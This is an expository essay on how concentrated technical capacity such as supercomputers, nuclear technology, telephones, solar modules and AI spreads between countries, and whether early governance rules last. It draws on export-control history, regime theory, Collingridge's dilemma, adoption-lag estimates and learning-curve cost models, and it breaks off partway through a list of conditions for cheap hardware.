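# How concentrated technical capacity spreads, and whether early governance rules last

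## What concentrated capacity, diffusion and early governance mean

In 1992 the US Commerce Department set the threshold for a high-performance computer, commonly called a supercomputer, at 195 million theoretical operations per second. American companies needed a licence to sell computers above that threshold abroad. By 2004 most new desktop computers, sold off the shelf, ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 million operations per second, roughly thirty to sixty times the 1992 threshold. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) give both figures in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for the US Congress. They add that before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, and American firms had made almost all of them.

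Many technical capacities have had roughly this history, though they have spread at very different speeds and some have hardly spread at all. A technical capacity is the ability to make or use a technology at a stated level of performance. It is concentrated while a few actors, usually states or firms, hold most or all of it, and diffusion is its spread from those first holders to others. Governments often write the first rules for a technology while the capacity is still concentrated, as the Commerce Department did. This raises the questions of how far the capacity will spread and whether the rules will still matter once it has. Both questions apply to textile machinery, nuclear weapons, radio and recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources), as well as to computers and AI.

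An export licence, the instrument used in the computer case, is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Whether an American seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Classification*. Most commercial exports don't need a licence. A control threshold is a number above which a rule starts to apply, such as the 195 million.

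### Making, owning and using

People say a country "has" a technology whether it can make the technology, owns one that somebody else made, or uses one that somebody else owns and runs.

In the 1990s, Russia acquired American computers for its nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 without gaining the ability to build more of them. After the United States had refused several computer exports for nuclear-related work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the licence rules and installed them at the laboratory. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that after two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial centre in the same town, which partly undid the transfer.

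Knowledge is much harder to hand back. When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, Oppenheimer (1946), in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, listed knowledge, from pure theory to "the intimate practical details of know-how", among the elements of the American monopoly. He warned that passing on any part of it could speed up a rival's effort. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

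People can also use a technology through a service, without holding the device. They might rent time on a distant computer or send questions to an AI model that runs on its developer's machines. The provider can monitor their use, restrict it or cut it off. When a service has millions of customers and one supplier, its use has spread very widely but the ability to make it has not spread at all, so the technology can accurately be called both ubiquitous and a monopoly.

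Even owning a supercomputer may not give a buyer the capacity that people worry about. A fast computer can simulate a nuclear explosion, but the simulation also needs data and codes that come partly from real tests. Few countries have run such tests, and those that have guard the results closely.

### A fixed level and the gap to the leader

The 1992 level of computing spread to ordinary desks, but the leaders stayed far ahead and kept improving. In January 2005 the fastest computer in the world, built by IBM, reached 92 trillion calculations per second, up from a record of 41 trillion about a year earlier. The IBM machine was about 10,000 times as fast as a 2004 desktop, though this comparison is rough because the two measures count operations differently.

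Which of these matters depends on what the capacity is for. The designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 million operations per second, about a quarter of what mass-produced processors offered by the time of the briefing. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. A dangerous task that needs only a fixed amount of computing stays feasible at that amount however far the leaders advance, and more actors can afford it every year. Competition between rivals depends instead on how each compares with the leaders. McLoughlin and Fergusson report the view that each new and more sophisticated generation of nuclear weapons requires the most advanced machines. On that view, a country using the best computer of the previous decade would still be behind.

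If officials write a rule to keep some task out of reach, the rule has failed once the technical capacity it requires is on sale. A rule meant to preserve a lead can work for much longer, as long as officials keep raising the threshold.

### What it means for rules to last

A governance regime is the set of rules, institutions and shared expectations that regulate a capacity. The term comes from the study of international relations, where Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in some field. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific instructions and prohibitions, and procedures are the ways members make collective decisions. In the computer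 case, the belief that fast machines help weapons programmes would be a principle, the duty not to supply hostile states would be a norm, and the figure of 195 million would be a rule.

For Krasner, a regime is more than a bargain of convenience because it involves some sense of obligation that lasts beyond the immediate situation. He reports the political scientist Robert Jervis's view that the great powers' restraint in Korea and other limited wars did not qualify, because it followed from short-term calculation and changed when the calculation did.

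Krasner argues that new rules and procedures are changes within a regime, and that only new principles or norms make it a different one. By that test, the Commerce Department could raise its threshold many times and still run the same regime. The test can be hard to apply, because a regime's own members may disagree about whether it has survived. When international trade rules began to allow special treatment for poorer countries, rich governments described it as a temporary departure within the existing system, while speakers for the poorer countries saw it as a change to the system itself.

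A regime can also last in different senses. It persists formally if its rule or body still exists in law, and functionally if it still changes what actors do. One can continue without the other. In January 2001, President Clinton kept American controls on fast computers because a statute required them, while saying that they lacked any meaningful standard. Krasner calls a regime "weakened" when its members increasingly act against its rules, and gives the protection of diplomats as an example. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken it, but their secrecy suggests that they still accept the norm. The Iranian government openly challenged the norm itself when it backed the seizure of American diplomats.

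Formal persistence is easy to check by looking up the law. Assessing functional persistence requires a judgement about what actors would have done without the rule, since everyone may obey a rule that nobody wanted to break.

An early rule can also serve as a template, whose form or details others copy. A template may outlive the original rule or succeed where it failed. The rule's influence then depends on how later entrants behave, meaning the actors who gain a capacity after someone else has made its first rules.

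### The argument for making rules early

People who want early rules for a powerful technology usually rely, more or less openly, on an argument with four premises:

1. A few actors hold the capacity at first.
2. Many will hold it later.
3. Rules are easier to agree on and enforce while few hold it.
4. Rules from that period will still bind actors, or others will copy them, once many hold the capacity.

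The early period is therefore the time to make the rules.

A real government body reasoned in nearly this way in March 1946. Oppenheimer's text is part of a plan for international control of atomic energy, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after the two officials who oversaw it. The report accepted that the American monopoly looked strong but expected that "this advantage will disappear". It called for an international system to be in place before that happened, and expressed the hope that the system's patterns of cooperation would become a precedent for other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI. It contends that early policy choices shape long-term outcomes, which social scientists call path dependence. Drawing on the history of internet governance, it also argues that the opportunity to set up effective AI rules may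 not stay open indefinitely.

The least controversial premise is that a few actors hold the capacity at first, once it is clear whether one is counting makers, owners or users. People already disagreed in 1946 about whether many would hold it later. Some argued that no other country could match American technical experience or the industry behind it. The plan replied that the basic science was known worldwide, that every country wanted the same industry for its own prosperity, and that the incentive to catch up was overwhelming. These are good reasons to expect the monopoly to end, but weaker reasons to expect many holders, because a second country is enough to end a monopoly.

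Some theory supports the claim that rules are easier to establish while few hold a capacity. Krasner describes a view, which he associates with the economists' idea of public goods and with the political scientist Robert Keohane, that a dominant power supplies what a regime needs to work and does so for its own benefit. A dominant power can also impose rules by rewarding those who comply and punishing those who refuse. But strength is not sufficient. The economist Charles Kindleberger thought that effective leadership could have prevented the depression of the 1930s, when the United States was able to lead but unwilling, and Britain was willing but unable. Having few holders also helps little if they are bitter rivals. Krasner notes that there is no room for a regime where each side cares only about its advantage over the other, and Jervis found few regimes in military security.

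This leading reason to think that rules are easier to make early is also a reason to doubt that they will last, which is a problem for the fourth premise. If rules come easily because one actor is strong enough to pay for them or impose them, they should weaken as diffusion erodes that actor's advantage. Krasner draws this conclusion for imposed regimes and cites colonialism, whose norms collapsed as the European states lost power.

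Other scholars in Krasner's collection disagreed. Arthur Stein expected smaller states to start contributing their share once they saw that the leader would no longer carry the costs, so a regime could emerge stronger from the leader's decline. Oran Young thought habit would help sustain regimes, as people who first obeyed under pressure came to regard the rules as legitimate. Similarly, Krasner remarks that most American drivers would feel at least a twinge of discomfort at running a red light at an empty junction. Susan Strange thought the idea of a regime misleading, because such arrangements are easily upset when bargaining power or national interests shift. These are rival expectations illustrated with examples, and only the record of particular regimes can decide between them. Copying is a partly separate question, since a state can copy a rule from a leader that no longer has any hold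 over it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that making rules early is wise, because the rules might be bad, and then their durability would be a defect. The main reason to fear this comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who in 1980 described what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (his book, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes costly because of what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which people and industries have adjusted to the technology, so changing it means changing them too.

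The computer threshold is a small example of the ignorance he had in mind. Limiting the speed of individual machines made sense in the early 1990s, when nearly all supercomputers were stand-alone devices. Users then learned to link cheap computers into clusters that could approach the performance officials were trying to control, even though each computer stayed under the limit. The atomic planners of 1946 had seen the general problem when they pointed out that an inspector cannot look intelligently for a device whose working principle he has never heard of.

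Entrenchment and diffusion can happen at different speeds. A service that one firm runs and half the economy depends on is deeply entrenched but still concentrated. A rule for it would be easy to negotiate, in the sense that there is only one supplier to talk to, but very hard to apply. The early period in the four-premise argument may therefore last longer than the period in which change is easy, or end sooner. For AI, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

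Writers draw opposite advice from the dilemma. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries on their preparation for the possibility of sentient AI, treats it as a reason to build governance now, while AI designs and institutions are still flexible. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: regulation agile enough to follow new knowledge, and earlier prediction of what a technology might do. The dilemma alone cannot settle when to act, because it gives a reason to act early and a reason to expect early action to be ill-informed. It supports building the capacity to govern (expertise, monitoring, a body with authority to act) more strongly than it supports detailed rules. Waiting may also reduce ignorance less than Collingridge's version suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension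 between knowledge and control is more than a matter of timing. If so, some of the ignorance will remain even when the technology is old.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He advised favouring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to repair. In practice, that meant keeping several technical options open, avoiding large fixed costs when nobody knows how much a mistake would cost, and choosing many small units over a few huge ones, even if they were somewhat less efficient. He distrusted projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure, and his cases included nuclear power and the space shuttle.

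This advice is hard to reconcile with the hope for lasting rules, because a rule that its makers can easily correct is also one that a later government can easily drop. Krasner's distinction suggests a partial solution, which is to fix the principles and norms but leave the numbers and procedures open to revision. That works only as long as the members agree about which is which, and the trade dispute shows that they may not. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in decisions about it, but gave little guidance on how to identify them or give them real influence. Early rules make that problem worse, because later entrants must obey rules they had no part in writing.

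## How long technologies have taken to spread between countries

The argument for early rules assumes that a capacity held by a few actors now will eventually spread to many. The best general evidence on how long this takes comes from economists, who have spent decades measuring how technologies move between countries. Their data apply much better to some kinds of technology than to others.

### The S-shaped curve

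The usual starting point is hybrid corn. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches charted the share of corn land in parts of the American Midwest that farmers had planted with the new hybrid seed. The share rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared a ceiling. The standard formula for a curve of this shape is the logistic:

share at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling, b sets the speed and a sets the timing. The curve is steepest when the share reaches half of K, at t = −a/b. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the UN's intellectual property agency, describes two kinds of explanation for the shape. In one, potential adopters differ in size or skills, so the technology becomes worthwhile for them at different times. In the other, each adoption affects everyone else's decision, for instance because people learn from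 their neighbours and become less uncertain.

The share of countries that have adopted a technology counts a country with one telephone exchange in its capital the same as a country with a phone in every kitchen. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that a technology's spread no longer follows the logistic curve when it is measured by how heavily each country uses the technology.

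### Reading two numbers from one curve

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn worked out how to analyze data on how much countries use a technology. For telephones, their method is to divide the number of calls in a country by the country's output and plot the logarithm year by year. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* does this for landline calls in the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The six lines look roughly like the same curve shifted sideways and up or down.

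The sideways shift gives the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. If telephones reached one country 40 years after another, the later country's curve would sit 40 years to the right of the other's. The vertical shift gives the intensity of use. If a country's telephone use, relative to income, settles at a quarter of another's, its curve sits a constant distance below the other's, because equal ratios are equal distances on a logarithmic scale.

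The difficulty is that a country with few telephones might have started late or might just use them little. Comin and Hobijn separate the two by the bend of the curve. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(use) = c + log(GDP) + bt + k·log(t − T) − an adjustment for income per head

T is the year the technology arrived, and c is the vertical position, which differs between countries. The model uses the same b and k for every country, estimated from American data. The k term adds growth of k/(t − T) a year, which is ten times as large five years after arrival as fifty years after. So if growth in telephone use is slowing sharply, the telephone must have arrived recently.

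*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) uses a later version of this method and estimates that telephones reached countries an average of 49 years after their invention in 1876. Average intensity of use was about a third of the Western level. The lag was 4 years or less in a tenth of the countries and 92 years or more in another tenth.

These arrival dates are inferred from the shape of a curve, and nobody has checked them all against records of first use. In an earlier draft of their study, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The method also fails often. They dropped about a third of their 1,278 country-technology pairs, mostly because the estimate put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Some estimates failed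 because the data were noisy or the records began long after the technology had arrived. Fink and colleagues could keep telephone estimates for only 49 of 139 countries. The assumption that the curve bends the same way in every country has held up better. When Comin and Mestieri let the bend vary by country, they could not reject a common bend in 94% of cases.

### Faster arrival, unequal use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) applied the method to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. Fink and colleagues found an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. Newer technologies arrived much sooner, and according to the 2008 draft, the acceleration began long before the digital era. The estimates below come from Fink and colleagues, with intensity converted from logarithms.

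| Technology (invention date used) | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles (1779) | 117 years | 86% |
| Steam and motor ships (1788) | 119 years | 62% |
| Railway freight (1825) | 75 years | 74% |
| Telephones (1876) | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity (1882) | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars (1885) | 39 years | 24% |
| Personal computers (1973) | 14 years | 50% |
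| Mobile phones (1973) | 14 years | 43% |
| Internet (1983) | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G networks (2009) | 2 years | 135% |

Part of the fall in lags depends on the date from which they are measured. The 4G lag is counted from the first commercial service, in Norway, after development was finished. The lag for electric cars is counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype and is about 37 years almost everywhere, which puts adoption in 2010, the first year in the electric-car data. Recent technologies also can't have long lags yet, since a country that gets 4G in 2035 is missing from today's average. Still, the drop from more than a century for spindles to 14 years for personal computers is probably too big for such effects to explain.

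Comin and Mestieri asked whether poor countries had shared in the acceleration. Using data on 25 technologies, they compared Western countries (a group that includes Japan) with the rest. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was about 0.8% shorter in Western countries and 1.1% shorter elsewhere, so arrival times converged. But intensity of use diverged, falling outside the West by about 0.5% relative to the Western level for each later year of invention.

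An earlier version of the study, by Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), illustrates both trends with two pairs of countries. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships ran 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers ran only 11 years behind America's. But the vertical gap between the curves was larger for computers, corresponding to roughly a fivefold difference in use relative to income, compared with two and a half times for ships.

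A technology can reach a country and still be little used there. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) estimates how many years earlier the United States had used a technology as intensively as another country. In 1970, 32 of 112 countries used cars no more intensively than the United States had in 1908, the year Henry Ford sold his first Model T. Countries that trailed in one technology tended to trail in the others, and those furthest behind in electricity in 1950 were generally also far behind in computers half a century later.

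*Five Facts* found that, within a typical technology, countries converge by about 4% a year. This appears to conflict with the finding above, but both can be true. Countries that start late can catch up in telephones decade by decade, while newer technologies move toward larger long-run gaps than telephones did.

Comin and Mestieri then put the trends in lags and intensity into a model of economic growth. The 2013 version reproduced 80% of the widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. The 2017 version reproduced 75%, and a 2013 variant with a more flexible link between income and demand for technology reproduced 67%. The model is weakest on causation, since countries may use fewer machines because they are poor. It does adjust for the effect of income on demand, but Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why technology use diverged.

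### Whether the gap in use has narrowed

Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use technologies at about 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. That average seems to include the advanced economies, which make up over a quarter of the observations. A regression in the same paper puts the figure at 44%.

They also report that the gap in use has recently started to close, but the evidence for this is thin. Relative intensity in developing economies fell by 0.29% with each later year of invention for technologies from before 1990, then rose by 1.2% a year for later ones. The later group contains only 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and the data for these count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage can't exceed 100% of a population, so the 135% figure for 4G must partly reflect the model's adjustments. Mobile phones themselves, which the dataset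 lists separately, are at 43%. The gap in arrival times, by contrast, has narrowed a great deal over two centuries.

### What the samples leave out

The 41-year average lag would be a poor forecast of how soon a new technology will reach other countries, even for an ordinary technology. A tenth of the estimates behind it are 7 years or less, and a tenth are 81 years or more. Differences between technologies, taken alone, explain about 58% of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explain 28%. The lag therefore depends mostly on the nature of the technology, which is what people know least about when it is new.

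The more serious problem is that these studies selected technologies that had already spread widely. The main database covers 104 technologies, from which Comin and Mestieri kept the 25 with broad coverage of rich and poor countries and a record of early adoption. They assume that these 25 are representative of everything invented in the period. Fink and colleagues also started from technologies that both rich and poor economies had widely adopted. This approach excludes technologies that stayed in a few countries, such as nuclear weapons. Adding nuclear weapons wouldn't fix the average lag, because most countries have never acquired them and so have no lag to include. The data therefore show how long technologies took to spread when they did, but not how likely a technology is to spread.

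The technologies that passed are also mostly civilian goods with willing sellers. Many became cheaper over time, and for most, no government was trying hard to keep them from foreigners. A weapon, or a machine under a strict export ban, may spread quite differently.

Even a correct arrival date reveals little about who controls a technology. The aviation series measure passengers and freight, so a country can score well without building any aircraft. A 4G network counts in full even if all its equipment came from abroad. The record is therefore decent evidence that many countries will *use* an openly sold technology within a few decades, and perhaps within a few years if it is digital. It is much weaker evidence that many will be able to make it, which is often the capacity that worries the people who write early rules.

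### AI use by country

Generative AI reached most countries almost at once, because a chatbot needs only a browser and an internet connection. Fink and colleagues state, without giving a source, that the United States' share of the traffic fell from more than 70% at launch to about 25% a month later.

The main cross-country series on later use with a published method comes from Microsoft, which sells AI products. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The company adjusts anonymised records of activity on its own platforms for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. The world figure rose from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives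 18.8% for the following quarter.

Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) that its estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain, and that the series leaves out AI features inside other software. It assigns the regional average to countries with too little data, including many in Sub-Saharan Africa, so the series is a weak guide to differences among the poorest countries.

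Microsoft describes a widening divide between the Global North and South. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026 and 12.6 in the second quarter (28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South). The South's rate hardly changed relative to the North's, going from 57% of it to 56% over the whole period. Internet access accounts for part of the difference. Dividing Microsoft's early-2026 rates by the share of people online gives about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South.

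Language seems to matter too. South Korea's rate rose from 30.7% to 37.1% in one quarter, and Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better.

All these rates count people, as Griliches counted acres. Someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day, so the rates can't show whether countries are diverging in how intensively they use AI, as they did with telephones and cars. The rates also don't measure who makes the models. In early 2026 the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%, while the United States, home of OpenAI and Anthropic, ranked 21st with 31.3%.

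## When hardware becomes cheap, and when it does not

In 1956 a solar module cost $256 per watt of output in full sunlight, or about $1,910 in 2013 prices. By 2013 it cost 82 cents per watt. Nuclear electricity in the United States has become more expensive since the first commercial nuclear power station opened, also in 1956. Coal, after inflation, costs about what it did in 1890. Farmer and Lafond (2015) compare the three in *How predictable is technological progress?* to show that costs can follow very different paths. A government that relies on a machine's high cost to limit who can have it needs to know which path that cost will follow.

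### Two laws of falling cost

The older of the two standard formulas comes from aircraft. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalises this:

cost of a unit = a × X^−w

X is cumulative output, the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how fast the cost falls. The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative output, and equals 1 − 2^−w. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.32 as a typical value of w. The learning rate is then 20%, so the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th.

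Small differences in the learning rate compound as cumulative output doubles. After ten doublings, a machine that began at $1 million would cost about $107,000 at a learning rate of 20%, but $599,000 at 5%. Ten doublings multiply cumulative output by 1,024, and each one requires making as many units as were made in all the years before it. A product that sells in dozens therefore gets through only a few doublings.

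*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate what later fusion plants would cost. The learning rate has to be an assumption, because there is no production history to estimate it from.

The second formula comes from Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised Moore's law applies the idea to the cost of any product:

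cost at time t = p₀ × e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the initial cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling. In Farmer and Lafond's data, μ is about −0.5 for transistors, a fall of 39% a year, and −0.1 for solar modules. The formula doesn't include output.

### How far the trends can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond tested such trends on cost histories for products ranging from memory chips to beer. They started with 66 products and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. Their results can therefore help predict whether costs that are already falling will continue to fall, but not whether a new product's costs will start to.

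Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by its usual amount plus a random shock:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + shock

A shock in this model is permanent. If a shortage pushes the price up this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Forecasters using the older method, which fits a straight line through the whole history, would expect the price to return to the line.

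For the test, they put themselves at a date in the past, estimated μ from six years of data, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecast with what happened. They did this 6,391 times. Forecasts go wrong for two reasons: shocks pile up, and the estimate of μ is itself a little off, which does more damage the further ahead one looks. For a horizon of τ years and an estimate based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

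τ + τ²/m

With m = 5, this comes to 1.2 at one year and 30 at ten years. The typical error is the square root of this value, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one.

Errors in the real data grew at about this rate. They were larger throughout than independent shocks would produce, and the model matched them once it included a tendency for good years to follow good years. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the histories were long enough to check this.

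From 33 yearly changes in solar module prices, the researchers forecast a further fall of about 10% a year, but they still gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Their formula gives a median 2030 price of about 15 cents a watt, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. Products that improved faster also varied more around their trend, so the timing is hardest to predict for the hardware most likely to become cheap. An official who bases a control threshold on a ten-year cost forecast should plan to revise the threshold.

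### Whether output lowers cost

A government can make a technology cheap by buying a lot of it if Wright's law is causal, but not if cost simply falls with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared forecasts from the two laws on 51 technologies, nearly the same set as before. The errors were almost equal. Wright's law did slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. Its forecasts also had an advantage because they used the true figures for future output.

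The two laws nearly tie because cumulative output is a running total, so one bad year barely changes it. If yearly output grows by 10% on average, growth in the total fluctuates only a little over a fifth as much as growth in yearly output. Because the total rises by nearly the same percentage every year, forecasting from it is much like forecasting from the date. If the total grows at a steady rate r, then μ = −w × r, and the two laws make the same forecast.

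The estimates below come from Lafond and colleagues, converted from logarithms.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Growth in cumulative output per year | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 89% | 38% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| Milk | 2% | 0.7% | 83% |

The formula presumably overstates how fast dairy farmers learn when it puts their rate at more than three times that of solar module makers. Milk, which the data track by a measure of performance instead of cost, improved by about 2% a year for nearly eight decades, while cumulative output, as the researchers reconstruct it, hardly grew. The formula attributes all of that improvement to the small growth in output, including whatever came from other changes in dairy farming.

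A falling price can also cause output to rise, because a cheaper product usually sells more. This would produce the same curve even if nobody learned anything from making the product.

Better evidence comes from the Second World War, when US demand for military equipment depended little on price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses this as a natural experiment. According to a seminar abstract from INET Oxford, the rise and fall in wartime production helped because output, cumulative output and time stopped moving together. The paper attributes about half of the fall in cost to growing experience and half to a trend that would have occurred anyway.

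If the same split held for a product with an observed learning rate of 20%, each extra doubling of output would by itself cut the cost by about 11%. Ten extra doublings would leave the cost at 33% of its starting level, compared with 11% under Wright's law if experience causes the whole decline. The split may be quite different for civilian goods in peacetime, but the result is a good reason to think that large orders push costs down, though by less than the usual learning rates imply.

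### Why some designs improve faster

Neither law explains why transistors improved so much faster than wind turbines. McNerney and colleagues built a deliberately simple model to find out. In it, a technology has n components, which can be physical parts or steps in a factory process. A change to one component affects d of them, meaning itself and d − 1 others. Improvement happens by trial and error:

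1. An engineer picks a component at random and changes it.
2. Every component that depends on it changes too, so all d of them get new random costs.
3. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the engineer keeps the change. Otherwise everything stays as it was.

Progress slows even for a component that affects nothing else. Once its cost has fallen to a tenth of the possible range, only one random attempt in ten will beat it. Progress slows much more when components are linked. If the costs of three linked components have each fallen to a tenth of the range, an attempt succeeds only when three new random costs add up to less than the old total, which has about a 1 in 220 chance.

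Over many attempts, the cost follows Wright's law with w = 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1, the learning rate is 50% when d is 1, about 21% when d is 3 and about 7% when d is 10. In the long run, the total number of components does not affect the learning rate, so a technology with thousands of parts can improve quickly if engineers can change them one at a time. When some components are more entangled than others, the slowest to improve eventually dominates the cost. If a design has a single such bottleneck, its cost tends to stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly.

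Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies. They concluded that much of the difference in rates between technologies comes from how complex the design is and how much each unit has to be customised. Their interview with the journalist David Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, explains the scheme.

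Schmidt judges a technology's complexity by asking what else has to change when one part does. A phone can take a bigger battery without trouble, but a wind turbine with longer blades may at some point fall apart. Technologies also differ in how much customisation they need. A solar module looks much the same in India and Switzerland, but installers have to adapt a rooftop system to the roof, and the design of a biomass plant depends on its fuel. By these two measures, solar modules and LED lamps should get cheaper fastest, cars and wind turbines more slowly, and nuclear plants and building retrofits slowest of all.

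Schmidt added a complication, based on work that was then unpublished, that fast learning seems to need some complexity in *manufacturing*. Making a stone axe takes perhaps five steps, which leaves little to improve. A solar module takes hundreds, and most of the savings came from improving these steps, for instance by slicing silicon more thinly and wasting less of it. Schmidt's point is compatible with McNerney's model as long as a factory can change most steps separately, though extra steps don't speed up progress in that model.

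The typology is less precise than the model, and people who assign a technology to a category usually already know whether it became cheap. Malhotra and Schmidt call for more systematic and replicable ways to measure both features.

### Solar modules and nuclear plants

Solar modules fit both accounts well. Lafond and colleagues estimate a learning rate of 23%, and they cite a 2013 review by de La Tour and others that found an average of 20.2% across earlier studies. In McNerney's model, 23% corresponds to a γd of about 2.6, a low degree of entanglement. However, that γd is calculated from the learning rate, so it does not test the model. A test would require engineers to map the dependencies first and then predict the rate.

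The gains also spread between countries. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) describes how early adopters such as Germany paid high prices for modules and later adopters benefited. Western and Chinese firms exchanged knowledge in the early 2000s, and Chinese firms came to dominate in both cost and technology. Cheap modules thus made solar power easy to acquire without spreading the ability to make modules competitively.

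The rest of a solar installation has fallen in cost more slowly than the module. Eash-Gates (2019), in *Modeling barriers to cost change in solar and nuclear energy technologies*, counted nearly 600 interactions among 30 or more elements in a conventional small solar project, and estimated that plug-and-play designs could remove two-thirds of them. Non-equipment costs for rooftop solar remain much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia. *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* warns that applying the module's rate of decline to the whole system will probably produce a wrong forecast. This contrast is useful evidence for the typology because it occurs within one technology, where the standard part became cheap faster than the part that installers have to adapt.

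The cost of nuclear plants is harder to explain. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France, so the learning rate was negative. Design complexity explains why costs fall slowly, but it doesn't by itself explain why they rose tenfold. In McNerney's model costs can't rise, because the engineer rejects every change that would raise them.

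Eash-Gates looked for causes outside the reactor's design. In the United States, later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, the opposite of what the industry expected. Indirect costs, which are separate from the technology, made up most of the rise between 1976 and 1987. For the reactor containment building, safety requirements and other causes contributed about equally to its rising cost. In recent American projects, crews installed materials up to thirteen times more slowly than standard cost guidelines suggest.

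In China, by contrast, construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Its state-owned nuclear companies borrow at low interest and have had stable rules and a long run of orders. They typically finish a reactor in five to six years, about half the time French and American builders need. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower costs mainly to domestic supply chains. Some Chinese-made components, including tubes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. A country can switch from imports only once for each part, which may be why costs then levelled off. South Korea reduced its costs in a similar way.

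Comparisons between countries are rough because of exchange rates and inflation. Still, institutions seem to largely determine whether a complex plant becomes more expensive over time, but they haven't produced a fall in cost like that of solar modules. China's costs halved, while the price of a solar module fell by a factor of more than 2,000.

### Conditions for cheap hardware

Seven conditions make it more likely that hardware will become cheap and widely available. The list runs from the best supported to the least.

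1. High volume. Dozens of cost histories link output to falling cost, and the wartime evidence suggests that a good part of the link is causal. A factory that makes thousands of units can also test a change within weeks, whereas the builder of a large plant may wait years for the next one.
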